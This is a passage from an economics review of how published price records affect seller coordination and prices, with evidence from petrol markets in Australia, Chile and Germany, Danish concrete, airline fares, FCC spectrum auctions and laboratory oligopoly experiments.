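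BP established the size of the daily cuts in a similar way. Between April and June 2009, 50 to 60% of its stations cut their prices by exactly two cents on the days between rises, and Caltex and Woolworths showed that they would do the same. BP returned to two-cent cuts in March 2010. By April more than half of the stations in each of the four big chains were making them, and by January 2012 the share ranged from 67% at Caltex to 94% at Woolworths. These stations kept to two cents even though, according to estimates cited by Byrne and de Roos, a station's daily sales rise by around 20% for each 1% it takes off its price.

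The two habits together raised margins on every day of the week. Stations cut two cents a day for six days after Thursday, whatever fuel cost that week, so a higher Thursday price meant higher prices on the other six days too. Until August 2012, BP set the Thursday price. The median price at its leading stations on Wednesday exactly matched each big chain's median on Thursday in at least 90% of weeks, and BP raised the margin in that price from 14.2 to 17 cents. After BP stopped leading, the chains corrected their own mistakes. A station priced two cents too high on Thursday typically cut four cents on Friday. Thursday margins reached about 19 cents by January 2015.

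Averaged over the whole week, margins in Perth rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents after. Part of that increase was nationwide. Compared with other Australian cities, Perth's margins rose by an extra 3.49 cents, or 64%, if the comparison starts in 2009, but by only 1.00 cent, or 19%, if it starts in 2003.

Neither figure measures the effect of disclosure. Fuelwatch had been running for nine years by then, and Byrne and de Roos's price records begin on the day it started, so there are no earlier prices to compare with. Sellers in the comparison cities also had some information about each other's prices, because Australian petrol chains shared them through a private exchange. The study can't show that margins would have stayed low without the website.

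The Perth case does show how sellers can find a pattern using only a public record. BP's rivals could infer what it wanted from its price changes, so the record helped them choose a pattern as well as police it. The website itself seems to have mattered. From 2011 BP kept changing which stations led the Wednesday rise and scattered them around the city, so that no station got a reputation for being expensive. A rival relying on its own staff to drive past BP's stations could easily have missed the signal, but with every price online, the weekly rise stayed as regular as before.

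Byrne and de Roos used the same public prices to document all of this. A monthly average for the city would have shown margins rising but hidden the individual weeks in which BP tested its rivals, so they needed more detailed data. They also needed years of it, because the change took more than three years to complete. They recommend that competition authorities collect similar records in other markets. Oversight using the Perth record was slow, though. BP's rivals could respond to its signals within a day, while Byrne and de Roos's article appeared nine years after the pattern took hold. Even then, they couldn't say that anyone had broken the law, which mainly targets direct communication between competitors, and they couldn't rule out that the chains had telephoned each other.

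### Chile's staggered website

In Chile, fuel prices can be compared before and after disclosure began. In February 2012 the government ordered stations to post their prices on a website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The region around Santiago joined in March, and the other regions followed in groups until July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, found no sign that anything but technical considerations determined the order, so it is reasonable to compare cities that had joined with cities that had not yet joined.

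A consumer agency had already been recording prices at a sample of stations in six large cities. Using its data for 2010 to 2013, Luco estimates that disclosure raised margins by about 6.5 pesos a litre (a little over one US cent), or 9% of the margin. The comparison group shrank every month and disappeared in July 2012, so the estimate depends heavily on a few months. It is still fairly stable, at 8.9% without the data after August 2012 and between 8 and 11% when any one city is left out.

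The effect of disclosure varied widely between neighbourhoods. Margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by about 4% in the richest. Luco also had data from a smartphone app that recorded where people were when they looked up fuel prices. Margins rose after disclosure where few people searched and fell where many did. Once Luco accounts for searching, the separate effect of income is no longer statistically significant.

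This is weaker evidence than the 9% average because nobody assigned people to search more in some places than in others, and prices may themselves affect how much people search. The app also couldn't distinguish drivers looking for cheap petrol from station managers checking competitors' prices.

Luco explains the results with a model of two stations. Some customers know the prices and others don't, and each station takes a while to notice the other's price cuts. If a website shortens that delay at once but drivers are slow to start using it, prices rise at first and fall later as more drivers learn to compare them. On this account, Chile's poorer neighbourhoods stayed in the early phase while some richer ones moved past it.

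The model fits the data, but faster detection alone seems too small a change to explain a 9% rise. Sellers with ordinary business patience can sustain coordination even if they take weeks to notice a price cut, and 89% of Chilean stations changed their prices only about once a week. The website may have helped stations more by letting them easily see every price in a city at once and follow a leader, as in Perth. Luco mentions a companion study with Lemus in which some stations, often belonging to the country's main brand, became price leaders after disclosure and raised margins around them. Margins also rose by similar amounts across brands, as one would expect if the stations were coordinating.

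Luco estimates that the average station made about $27,000 more in 2013 because of the higher margins. A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week could save between $8 and $38 a year by using the site to find the cheapest station nearby instead of picking one at random.

### Germany's conflicting studies

Before German fuel prices were published online, the country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, investigated the fuel market. It concluded in 2011 that prices were higher than they should be and that drivers knew too little about them. The big oil companies knew a great deal, because they required the stations under their brands to check local rivals' prices several times a day and report back.

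Since 31 August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to the authority's Market Transparency Unit, which passes the data to apps and websites for drivers. The unit officially launched on 1 December, after a trial that began in September. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, the data should also help the authority act against predatory pricing and other abuses of market power.

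All of Germany joined at once, so researchers have mostly had to compare it with other countries, and their results differ. In 2017 Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth compared Germany with 26 other European countries and found that both petrol and diesel prices had gone up.

Horvath (2019), in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, found the opposite. Petrol margins at 6,384 German stations averaged 8.7 euro cents a litre between May 2013 and March 2014. They were 1.7 to 2.4 cents lower after the unit started, which Horvath describes as a reduction of 20 to 25%. But margins also fell by 1.1 to 1.6 cents across the euro area. The better estimate of the unit's effect comes from Horvath's own comparison with 18 other euro countries, in which margins fell only about one cent more in Germany, or a little over a tenth of the average margin.

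*Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compared individual stations in Germany and France. France had required stations to publish prices since 2007, so the comparison is with a country whose disclosure rules stayed the same, not one without disclosure. The method, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to French stations whose prices had previously moved like German ones. Up to March 2014, German prices fell relative to French ones by 2.7% for petrol and 1.8% for diesel. Margins fell by about three cents for petrol and two for diesel, at a time when average margins on both were around 11 cents.

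Montag later summarised a newer version of the work for the website ProMarket and reported larger falls in pump prices, of four to six cents for petrol and two to four for diesel. These figures include tax, so they aren't directly comparable with margins. There is also reason to discount the larger estimates, because the 2023 draft uses prices at 5 pm, when many Germans fill up. Stations may have cut prices at popular times while raising them at others. Average margins fell by only one to two cents over the same period, according to industry figures.

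Horvath suggests that Dewenter and colleagues found a rise because they covered a much longer period, in which other things could have changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dewenter later found a fall over an even longer period, 2005 to 2018. That study, *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025), used the same weighting method as Montag and colleagues and estimated that the unit lowered German prices by two to three cents. The choice of comparison countries can't be the whole explanation either, because Montag and colleagues still found lower prices when they replaced France with the other 26 members of the EU.

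| Study | Comparison | Period | Estimated effect in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth | 26 other European countries | longer than Horvath's | petrol and diesel prices higher |
| Horvath | 18 other euro countries | 2012 to 2014 | petrol margins about 1 cent lower |
| Montag and colleagues, 2023 draft | French stations, weighted | April 2013 to March 2014 | petrol prices 2.7% lower, diesel 1.8% lower |
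| Bernhardt and colleagues | weighted comparison | 2005 to 2018 | petrol and diesel prices 2 to 3 cents lower |

The price rise appears only when the comparison covers a long period and uses an unweighted average of a broad group of countries. Over many years, a simple average of European countries picks up every national tax change, price rule and merger, which could hide an effect of a cent or two. The evidence now favours a modest fall in prices, most likely of between one and three cents.

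It is less clear whether the fall lasted. In Montag and colleagues' draft, the effect is largest in January 2014 and then shrinks to 1–2% of the price, at about the time Germans stopped searching Google for fuel-price apps. Bernhardt and colleagues, however, find the effect particularly in the long term. Over a long period, other developments could also have affected prices, such as the spread of pricing software at German stations.

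Other evidence also indicates that competition increased. *Increased Market Transparency in Germany's Gasoline Market* reports that pump prices followed cost increases more strongly than cost decreases before the website opened, and followed decreases more strongly afterwards. Haucap, Heimeshoff and Kehder found that drivers bought more of their fuel at cheap times in 2015 than in 2012, and concluded that the fear of collusion had been unwarranted.

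Stations responded by changing their prices more often. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) reports that the daily price cycle went from one peak to seven or eight, with more than 20 price changes a day at a typical station. In April 2026 Germany restricted when stations may raise their prices. Prices were already public by then, so the effects of that rule are not evidence about disclosure.

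### When disclosure lowers fuel prices

According to the final version of the German study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), disclosure is more likely to help customers when they know little about prices beforehand, there are many sellers, and somebody publicises the information. Montag's summary specifies at least three sellers and adds that they should already know one another's prices.

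Montag and colleagues compare petrol with diesel to test whether disclosure lowers prices by informing customers. The same stations sell both fuels, so the number of rivals and their ability to watch each other are the same, but the customers differ. German diesel drivers cover nearly twice as many kilometres a year, which gives them more reason to look for cheap fuel, and before 2013 they reported prices to a voluntary app about 64% more often per car. If disclosure works by informing customers, it should have less effect on diesel prices, because diesel drivers were probably better informed already, and diesel prices did fall less.

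This is the clearest evidence in the German research, because a change in how sellers monitored each other would have affected both fuels. A second test came some time after the website opened, when a Munich radio station began to broadcast the cheapest local prices several times a day. Petrol prices in its area fell by a further 0.2% and diesel prices by 0.5%. This supports the idea that publicity helps, but by the logic of the first test, petrol should have fallen more than diesel. Broadcasts near the Czech border had no measurable effect, perhaps because price-conscious drivers there were already filling up across the border, where fuel was about 20 cents cheaper.

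The number of sellers mattered less. Stations with no rival within five kilometres cut their prices least, and each additional competitor increased the cut only slightly. In Chile the number of nearby competitors made no significant difference.

The German research could not test whether it matters that sellers already know one another's prices, because the big companies were watching their rivals all over the country. The evidence that it matters comes from comparing Germany with places where prices rose, such as Chile and the Danish concrete market, and those places differ from Germany in many other ways. The reasoning is still sound, because a public record adds little for sellers who already see everything. The same should hold for AI agents that can already observe one another's prices. If they can't, a public log risks helping them coordinate on higher prices, a risk that the German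 website mostly avoided.

Customers also have to use the information. The German authority gave its data free to anyone who would pass it on to drivers, and a year later it listed 44 apps and websites using it. Three of the apps alone had more than 70 million page views in December 2014. Montag thinks developers in Australia and Chile found the data harder to get. Byrne and de Roos estimate that 10 to 15% of shoppers in Perth use the Fuelwatch site on a given day, which evidently wasn't enough to stop the chains from raising their margins.

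Italy went further and showed prices to drivers who hadn't looked for them, on motorway signs that list the prices at nearby stations. Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices* reports that when Rossi and Chintagunta compared prices before and after the signs went up, they found that petrol had become one euro cent a litre cheaper, about 20% of the stations' margin. Motorways are an unusual market because drivers pass the stations in order and can't easily turn back. Without a sign, it is hard for them to know whether the next station is cheaper. A station's manager has only a few rivals to track and probably learned little from the signs. Italy's result therefore fits the German conditions well, but it may not carry over to a city.

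The effect of disclosure also depends on whether customers shop around. In Germany the average local price fell by more than the lowest local price, so drivers who didn't shop around gained the most, whereas in Chile people who didn't shop around paid more.

A government could also publish only some of the prices. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, modelled the German market and calculated that drivers would do best if they saw only the cheapest 20% of offers, because stations would then compete to get on the list. Drivers' spending would fall by 1.2%. Austria similarly publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations. Bernhardt and colleagues find that Austria's limit on price increases lowered petrol prices at first, but that the transparency measures which followed reversed this and eventually raised them. One possible reason is that a list of the cheapest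 stations shows rivals who has just undercut them, and leaves out only the prices they least need to see.

### What a price effect leaves open

Britain's scheme, Fuel Finder, went live in February 2026. Experience in other countries suggests caution about any result from its first year. In Germany the effect on prices was largest about four months after the website opened, so an early study could make Fuel Finder look better than it will prove. An early study could also miss a harm that develops slowly. If economists had evaluated Fuelwatch in 2009, eight years after it began, they would have found low margins and no regular day for price rises.

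Most of the German estimates stop within about 15 months of the website's launch. They are good evidence that the website did not help sellers coordinate quickly, but much weaker evidence that it never would. Bernhardt and colleagues' result, which runs to 2018, is the main reason to think that the gains lasted.

A change in margins also combines the effects of what drivers and sellers did with the same information. The 9% rise in Chile could mean that the website helped sellers a little and drivers not at all, or that it helped sellers a lot and drivers almost as much. In the first case the government should get more drivers to use the site, and in the second it should look for a way to keep the data from sellers. Luco's neighbourhood results suggest the first case, but they are based on searches that people chose to make.

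Perth is the only one of these markets where researchers have traced sellers' coordination move by move, but they can't say what disclosure contributed there. In Chile and Germany they can estimate the effect of disclosure, but they have to infer how it came about from the kind of fuel people bought or the neighbourhood they lived in. To separate the effect of informing drivers from the effect of informing sellers, a government would have to give the prices to drivers in some towns and only to sellers in others, and none of these governments did.

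## Disclosure in other markets: a private petrol exchange, concrete, airlines and auctions

Australia's five big petrol retailers (BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven) shared their prices through a data company called Informed Sources. Each retailer uploaded the prices at all its stations every 15 or 30 minutes and saw the others' prices in return. Together the five set prices at more than two-thirds of the country's stations. Drivers got prices only twice a day, and only for some areas. This private exchange covered the cities that Byrne and de Roos compared with Perth.

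In August 2014 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Informed Sources and the five retailers to court over petrol prices in Melbourne. The ACCC alleged that a retailer could use the service to propose a price rise, watch how its competitors responded and, if too few followed, quickly withdraw the rise and punish those that hadn't followed. The ACCC had not estimated the cost to drivers, but it noted that an extra cent a litre would cost them about A$190 million a year.

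### Using prices to send messages

The ACCC's allegation covered price signalling as well as monitoring. A seller that can't talk to its rivals can show them the price it wants by charging it first, as BP did in Perth. This is expensive at a busy station, where drivers can see a cheaper rival across the road. Using a quiet suburban station instead costs little, but rivals may not notice the new price for hours.

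A shared record solves this problem. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication*, describe a signal they call a flare. A retailer briefly raises the price at one remote station, and its rivals see the new price on the exchange. A rival can accept by briefly matching it at a remote station of its own. Hardly any drivers pay the higher price in the meantime. Informed Sources keeps its 15-minute data private, so the researchers illustrate such signalling with FuelCheck, a public website on which New South Wales publishes petrol prices. As in Perth, sellers can signal this way even though drivers can read the record too.

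Retailers can also bargain through prices. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) follows a five-year change in how Melbourne's petrol retailers set prices. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, a report of a talk by Byrne, the retailers began by raising prices every Wednesday. Coles and BP went first. Smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, followed some hours later and took customers from the leaders in the meantime, which in effect compensated them for going along with the higher price.

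The retailers then disagreed about how long the delay should be. When a follower waited too long, the dominant retailer let prices collapse, in one case to below wholesale cost for four straight weeks. In the repeated-game models, a price war is a punishment. Byrne argues that the follower also learned from these wars that its rival would not accept two more hours of delay. The day of the price rise moved from Wednesday to Thursday, then to Friday, Saturday and Monday. For 18 months, prices varied so much between stations that drivers who shopped around saved more than usual.

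The leaders eventually changed the routine so that a few stations raised their prices first and the rest of the market followed over several days. Margins at the bottom of the cycle were close to zero, so followers gained little by waiting. The abstract of *Negotiating Coordination* reports that margins were by then 30% higher than at the start.

Byrne infers the offers and refusals from the timing of price changes, so this account of the bargaining is partly interpretation. Still, the outcome resembles what cartels have achieved by telephone. Byrne mentions a petrol cartel in Quebec whose members made up to 65 calls in a day to arrange one price rise. The Melbourne retailers took years, partly because staff set prices by hand and often had to guess what a rival meant. Byrne also suggests that Perth's sellers settled on a pattern more smoothly because they could change prices only once a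 day and so didn't have to agree on the hour. A rule that limits how often sellers change prices can therefore make it easier for them to agree.

### A settlement meant to lower prices

The case never went to trial. In December 2015 Coles agreed to leave the exchange when its contract ended in April 2016. The ACCC called this "an extremely positive step towards increasing competition in the petrol market". The other four retailers could stay if customers got the same price data at the same time as they did. According to the ACCC's *Petrol price information sharing proceedings resolved*, Informed Sources had to make the data free to consumers and available to third parties, such as app developers, on reasonable commercial terms. These conditions were to last five years from mid-2016.

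Formally, this made a private record public, but accounts differ on what drivers got. The ACCC's *Fuel price data can benefit motorists and retailers* describes the data as available to everyone since May 2016 through MotorMouth, a website and app. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) describe a much less useful product, with day-old prices that users had to reveal by tapping on each station, up to 30 times a week. In October 2022 the app averaged 1.9 stars out of five from 134 reviewers in Apple's store, while FuelCheck averaged 4.7 from 67,000. No outside developer built an app with the data.

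These accounts contradict each other on whether drivers saw current prices. But even if the data was current, so few people liked or used the app that a station would have gained little from it by cutting its price.

The other half of the settlement, under which Coles stopped uploading its prices, didn't go as planned either. On the day Coles stopped, Informed Sources sent people to read the prices off the signs at 75 Coles stations. By June they were reading the signs at 98 stations, about three-quarters of the chain in Melbourne, once a day. The four remaining retailers could therefore still see most of Coles's prices, while Coles could no longer see theirs live. Coles could have had its own staff watch nearby stations, but Byrne and colleagues found no sign that it collected prices systematically.

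Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) estimate that Coles's margin then rose by 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' margins by 3.4 cents. They used the exchange's own records for Melbourne from May 2015 to December 2017. The University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026) gives the same figures.

A simpler comparison in the 2023 draft gives smaller increases in margins. It compares the ten months from May 2016 with the same ten months a year earlier and weights each station's margin by its estimated sales. On this measure, Coles's margin rose by about four cents and those of the other four by between one and two cents. The increase drivers paid was smaller than the headline figures because they bought more at cheap stations and on cheap days.

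Coles left the exchange nationwide at once, so the study has no unaffected Australian city for comparison. It relies instead on a sudden change at a known time, in a market whose wholesale costs are public. However, Coles's prices diverged from its rivals' in March 2016, a few weeks before the contract ended. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Coles may have lost access to the data early, but they haven't seen the contract. The higher margins lasted until early 2019, when two of the chains went through major ownership changes.

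### Why a seller that can't see may charge more

A change in how often Coles cut prices suggests that it charged more because of the missing data, rather than simply deciding to raise prices that spring. Melbourne's prices followed a sawtooth like Perth's. After the exit, a Coles station made an average of 0.5 cuts in the first tenth of each cycle, down from 1.7, and each cut was larger. Coles also stopped cutting when its margin reached about 5.5 cents, whereas before the exit it had kept cutting until its margin reached zero. Its rivals cut as often as before, but in smaller steps.

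Byrne and colleagues explain the price rise with a model in which nobody colludes. Two stations stand at opposite ends of a road, and drivers living along it care about price and distance. Suppose drivers buy 1,000 litres a day in total, and distance matters enough for each station to earn a margin of 8 cents a litre under ordinary competition. Each station then sells 500 litres and makes $40 a day. A station's most profitable margin is halfway between 8 cents and its rival's margin.

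Now one station raises its margin to 12 cents. Its rival does best at 10 cents, which is higher than before but still below the first station's margin. If the first station sees this, it will want to cut to 9 cents, its rival will then want 8.5, and they will end up back at 8. If it can't see its rival's price, it stays at 12 and the rival stays at 10. Both then earn more because the first station can't respond to its rival's price: it sells only 375 litres but makes $45 a day, and the rival sells 625 and makes $62.50.

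So a firm that can't see its rivals' price cuts is committed to not responding to them. Its rivals know this, which gives them less reason to cut deeply. They gain more than the firm that loses its data, so each retailer would have preferred another to leave the exchange, which may be why none had left voluntarily.

Profits in Melbourne followed the same pattern. Byrne and colleagues estimate that Coles's daily profit rose by 4%, while those of its four big rivals rose by between 38% and 54%. They estimate the industry's total gain at about A$33 million a year, or nearly A$24 for each household with a car. These estimates are less certain than the margins, because they depend on a model of where people buy petrol and on a survey of fewer than 200 Melbourne drivers each year. In that survey, the share who usually bought from Coles fell from 44% in 2015 to 30% in 2017.

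The other four sellers could still see Coles's prices and respond, so the monitoring that mattered most for punishing Coles hardly weakened. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the theory that monitoring among sellers keeps prices high, and the settlement doesn't show much about what would happen if none of the five could see the others' prices. In an appendix, Byrne and colleagues also consider sellers that do collude and find that preventing one of them from seeing the others' prices makes a given high price harder to sustain. The sellers that can still see prices would do well even if the collusion broke down, so they have less to lose by cheating.

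The case suggests that an overseer could push prices up by barring one pricing agent from a log that its competitors can still read. That agent might undercut them less often, and they could raise their prices too.

### Removing more than one seller

The ACCC had also hoped that Coles's exit would disrupt the price jumps that began each cycle, but the jumps continued as before. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, built a model to explain why.

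Whoever raises prices first loses customers until the others follow. Suppose a petrol chain earns 4 a day while everyone's prices are low, 1 if it raises its prices alone, 6 if it keeps its prices low after a rival raises them, and 8 once everyone has raised them. If all the chains can see each other's prices, one can safely raise its prices first, because the others will see the rise and follow to earn 8 instead of 6.

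Cutting one chain off from the exchange's data doesn't prevent this. That chain can't tell whether anyone else has moved, but it knows that the others are watching, so it goes first and they follow. Coles took on this role after it left the exchange. The share of its stations that typically raised their prices on the day before the market-wide jump rose from 19% to 41%, while the share that did so on the day itself fell from 58% to 22%. Its rivals' timing barely changed.

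If two chains can't see each other's prices, neither can count on the other to follow an increase. Suppose they are the only two chains in the market, and each thinks the other is as likely to raise its prices as not. Raising prices earns a chain 1 if the other waits and 8 if the other also raises, an average of 4.5. Waiting earns 4 or 6, depending on what the other does, an average of 5, so both wait and prices stay low. But if a chain that raised its prices alone earned 3 instead of 1, raising would average 5.5 and both would do it. Removing two sellers from a record therefore keeps prices low only if going first is expensive. Drivers who can see prices make it more expensive, because they stop buying from whichever chain raises its prices first.

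This is only a prediction, because the settlement removed a single retailer. It also depends on how cautious the sellers are. Even when going first is expensive, two chains that expected each other to raise prices would both do so, and the model rules this out only by assuming that they make the less risky choice. A blind firm in the model also sees nothing until the end, while a real petrol chain can see the prices at stations across the road.

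### Concrete prices in Denmark

Petrol stations display their prices on large signs, so rivals can see what they charge even without an exchange. Sellers of ready-mixed concrete in Denmark, by contrast, negotiated discounts with individual builders, and rivals usually didn't know what a builder had paid. Stigler thought secret price cuts like these made collusion difficult.

In 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions. It hoped that better-informed buyers would make the market more competitive. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard report that average prices of the published grades rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while general inflation in Denmark was about 2%. The gaps between firms' prices also narrowed. The authority later stopped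 publishing the prices.

Albæk and colleagues concluded that neither a recovery in building nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They think publication let the firms compete less fiercely. Their study compares prices before and after publication in a small market, so it is weaker evidence than the staggered start of Chile's petrol website. But the price rise was large and came soon after publication.

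Publication could also have raised prices without any collusion. Once a discount is public, other builders will ask for it too, so each discount costs the seller more. Either way, sellers learned much more from publication than they did in Germany, where the big petrol companies already tracked each other's prices. Publication probably helped buyers less than in Germany, because concrete sets quickly and a builder can choose only among the few plants nearby.

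### Airline fares that nobody could buy yet

In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, alleging that the airlines used a shared database to discuss fares before charging them. The company collected fares from the airlines and sent them to other airlines and to travel agents' computer systems. Airlines could include the date on which sales of a fare would begin. An airline could therefore enter a higher fare that started in two weeks and see whether its rivals entered the same one. If they didn't, it could postpone or withdraw the fare without losing any sales, because passengers couldn't yet buy tickets at that price.

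Fares also carried footnote codes, which the airlines could use to link one route to another. Suppose airline A offers a discount on a route that is very important to airline B. B enters an equally low fare on one of A's best routes and gives both fares the same code. A can see that the new fare is a reply and that B will probably withdraw it if A withdraws the discount. If the list of fares had no codes or future dates, A would see that B had cut a price but would have to guess why.

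The airlines had all settled by 1994. According to Byrne and colleagues, the settlement limited their ability to announce future fares on individual routes before customers could buy tickets at those fares. The airlines could still see one another's current fares. The settlement therefore restricted the information that was most useful for sending messages to one another and least useful to passengers, although some passengers might have liked a warning that fares were about to rise.

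The settlement doesn't seem to have lowered fares for long. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement. Perhaps the airlines were more worried about the investigators than about the new rules. They may also have found other ways to signal. An airline can still raise a real fare over a weekend, when few business travellers book, and withdraw it on Monday if no competitor has matched it. This costs only slightly more than announcing a future fare, and closely resembles the flares of the Australian petrol retailers.

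### Bids with a message in the last three digits

Participants can send messages even through a record with no comments or future dates if they choose the numbers in it. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells radio licences in auctions where bidding on every licence stays open until nobody raises any bid. In the 1990s, after each round, it showed all bidders who had bid on each licence and how much they had bid, to help them judge what the licences were worth.

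In an FCC auction that ended in 1997, two telephone companies, US West and McLeod, were competing for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Companies normally bid in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win and in which US West had shown no earlier interest. The last three digits matched the Rochester licence number, so McLeod could work out that it would have to pay more in Iowa if it kept bidding for Rochester. It stopped bidding for Rochester.

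Cramton and Schwartz (2002), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the bids in this auction for coded endings and for retaliation of this kind. Only a small fraction of bidders commonly used these tactics, but they won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for it than others did. Signalling may not account for the whole discount, because these bidders may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The FCC's publication of bids made the signalling possible and also allowed Cramton and Schwartz to detect it.

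The FCC first made bidders choose from a list of preset amounts, so they could no longer put codes in the last digits. But a company could still retaliate without a code, and McLeod might guess the reason if it saw that US West had suddenly outbid it in Iowa. In its 2008 auction of frequencies in the 700 MHz band, the FCC also hid the bidders' identities from each other until the auction was over. Bidders still saw the prices, but they no longer had the information they needed to choose a target for retaliation. The FCC still knew who had made every bid. The drawback was that a company may want to know who is buying the neighbouring licences before it decides what its own is worth.

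### Israeli supermarkets and company filings

Publishing prices can lower them, even in an industry with a few large sellers. Since May 2015, Israel has required large food chains to post every store's prices online. Ater and Rigbi (2023), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, compared products covered by the rule with several groups of products that it didn't affect. Prices fell by 4 to 5%, and the price of the same product varied much less between stores.

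Newspapers and broadcasters played a large part in this. They used the data to compare the cost of a basket of groceries at different chains, and the cheap chains quoted the results in their advertisements, so shoppers could learn which chain was cheapest without looking anything up. This fits the finding from Germany that publicity helps disclosure lower prices. Supermarkets also sell thousands of products, so it is harder for them to settle on a common pattern of prices than for sellers of one or two grades of petrol or concrete. The Israeli study can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

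Companies sometimes choose to tell their competitors more than the law requires. Listed American companies have to file their important contracts publicly, but they can black out commercially sensitive details. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, found that when other countries made cartels riskier by offering leniency to members who confessed, American companies in the affected industries began to reveal more about their customers, contracts and products.

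Investors can use this information, and so can rivals who want to know which customers are already taken. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that some companies replaced secret collusion with tacit coordination through their public filings. The companies that disclosed more later became more profitable. Coordination could explain this, but companies that expect to do well may also be more willing to show investors their contracts.

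## Laboratory markets with human players

Economists can choose the disclosure rules in a laboratory, which they can rarely do in real markets. They put volunteers, usually students, in charge of imaginary firms and pay them according to the firms' profits. A computer usually plays the customers and nobody plays the regulator, so these experiments test only how sellers' information about one another affects prices.

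### Copying the most profitable seller

In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) divided 96 people in Berlin into groups of four. Each person ran a firm for 40 rounds. In half of the groups, players chose how much to produce, and in the other half they chose a price. Everyone knew the costs and the demand. After each round, players in some groups saw only the average of their rivals' choices, while players in the others also saw each rival's choice and profit.

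In the groups that chose quantities, the extra detail lowered prices, whereas it should have raised them if secret deviations were the main obstacle to collusion. Over the last 20 rounds, players who saw only averages produced 74.7 units each at an average price of 76, almost exactly the Nash equilibrium, in which each firm makes its best response to the others. Players who saw the details produced 83.4 units each, at a price of 52. Perfect collusion would have meant about 50 units each and a price of 151, and no group came close.

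Huck and colleagues attribute this to imitation, building on a model by Vega-Redondo (1997). Suppose four sellers can buy kettles for $20 each, and the selling price in dollars is 100 minus the total number they bring to market.

| Kettles brought by each seller | Price | Profit of the largest seller | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | $60 | $400 | $400 |
| 16, 10, 10, 10 | $54 | $544 | $340 |
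| 16, 16, 16, 16 | $36 | $256 | $256 |
| 18, 16, 16, 16 | $34 | $252 | $224 |
| 18, 18, 18, 18 | $28 | $144 | $144 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |

The four sellers earn the most as a group when each brings 10 kettles. If one brings 16, it earns more than the others, and they copy it. When all four bring 16, they are at the Nash equilibrium, and a seller that raises its output to 18 earns $4 less than before. But each rival earns $32 less, so 18 still looks like the most successful choice, and they copy that too. All four earn the same margin on each kettle, so the largest seller makes the most money as long as the price is above cost, and the others keep copying it until the price falls to cost.

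A seller that sees only its rivals' average can't tell which rival earned the most. It can still calculate its own best response, so it stays at 16.

The players' individual choices fit this explanation fairly well. Among those who chose quantities and saw the details, about half of decisions were within 10% of the previous round's most profitable choice, and only a third were within 10% of the best response. Rivalry could also produce this behaviour, since players who care about beating the others rather than about their own earnings would end up at the same output.

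When players chose prices, the average price was 41 with the extra detail and 45 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Huck and colleagues suggest that players can easily see that a lower price means less profit per unit, while the harm from producing more is less obvious.

### Separating actions from profits

Huck and colleagues showed actions and profits together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002) compared three levels of information in markets where three firms chose quantities. Players saw their rivals' total output, each rival's output, or each rival's output and profit.

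Offerman and colleagues expected the most collusion at the middle level of information, where players see each other's quantities but not profits. Suppose three kettle sellers bring 10 kettles each and one brings 16. A player who copies the top earner will bring 16. A player who instead picks the choice that would be best if everybody made it will bring 10, and needs to see only the quantities to do so. Offerman and colleagues call this following the exemplary firm. They report that the results fit their predictions "to a large extent", though the differences in their 1997 draft were small. According to Huck and colleagues, competition was slightly weaker when players saw individual quantities without profits than when they saw both. They also cite an experiment by Ruffle that found the opposite when sellers posted prices.

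These results suggest a way to reconcile Stigler with the imitation experiments. Information about actions may help sellers catch and punish a deviation, while information about profits encourages them to copy the most aggressive rival. *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017) makes it possible to test this across many experiments. It covers 18 studies of markets and 71 of public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. All the groups had more than two members, who played a fixed number of rounds and couldn't talk to each other.

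The scale for collusion in the markets runs from 0, the Nash equilibrium, to 1, the greatest joint profit. The estimates below hold constant the other kinds of feedback and some features of the game.

| What players saw after each round | Change in collusion (markets) | Change in share contributed (public goods) |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's profit | −0.64 | −12 percentage points |
| Each member's action | +0.49 | +6 percentage points |
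| Total or average of actions | +0.41 | no clear change |

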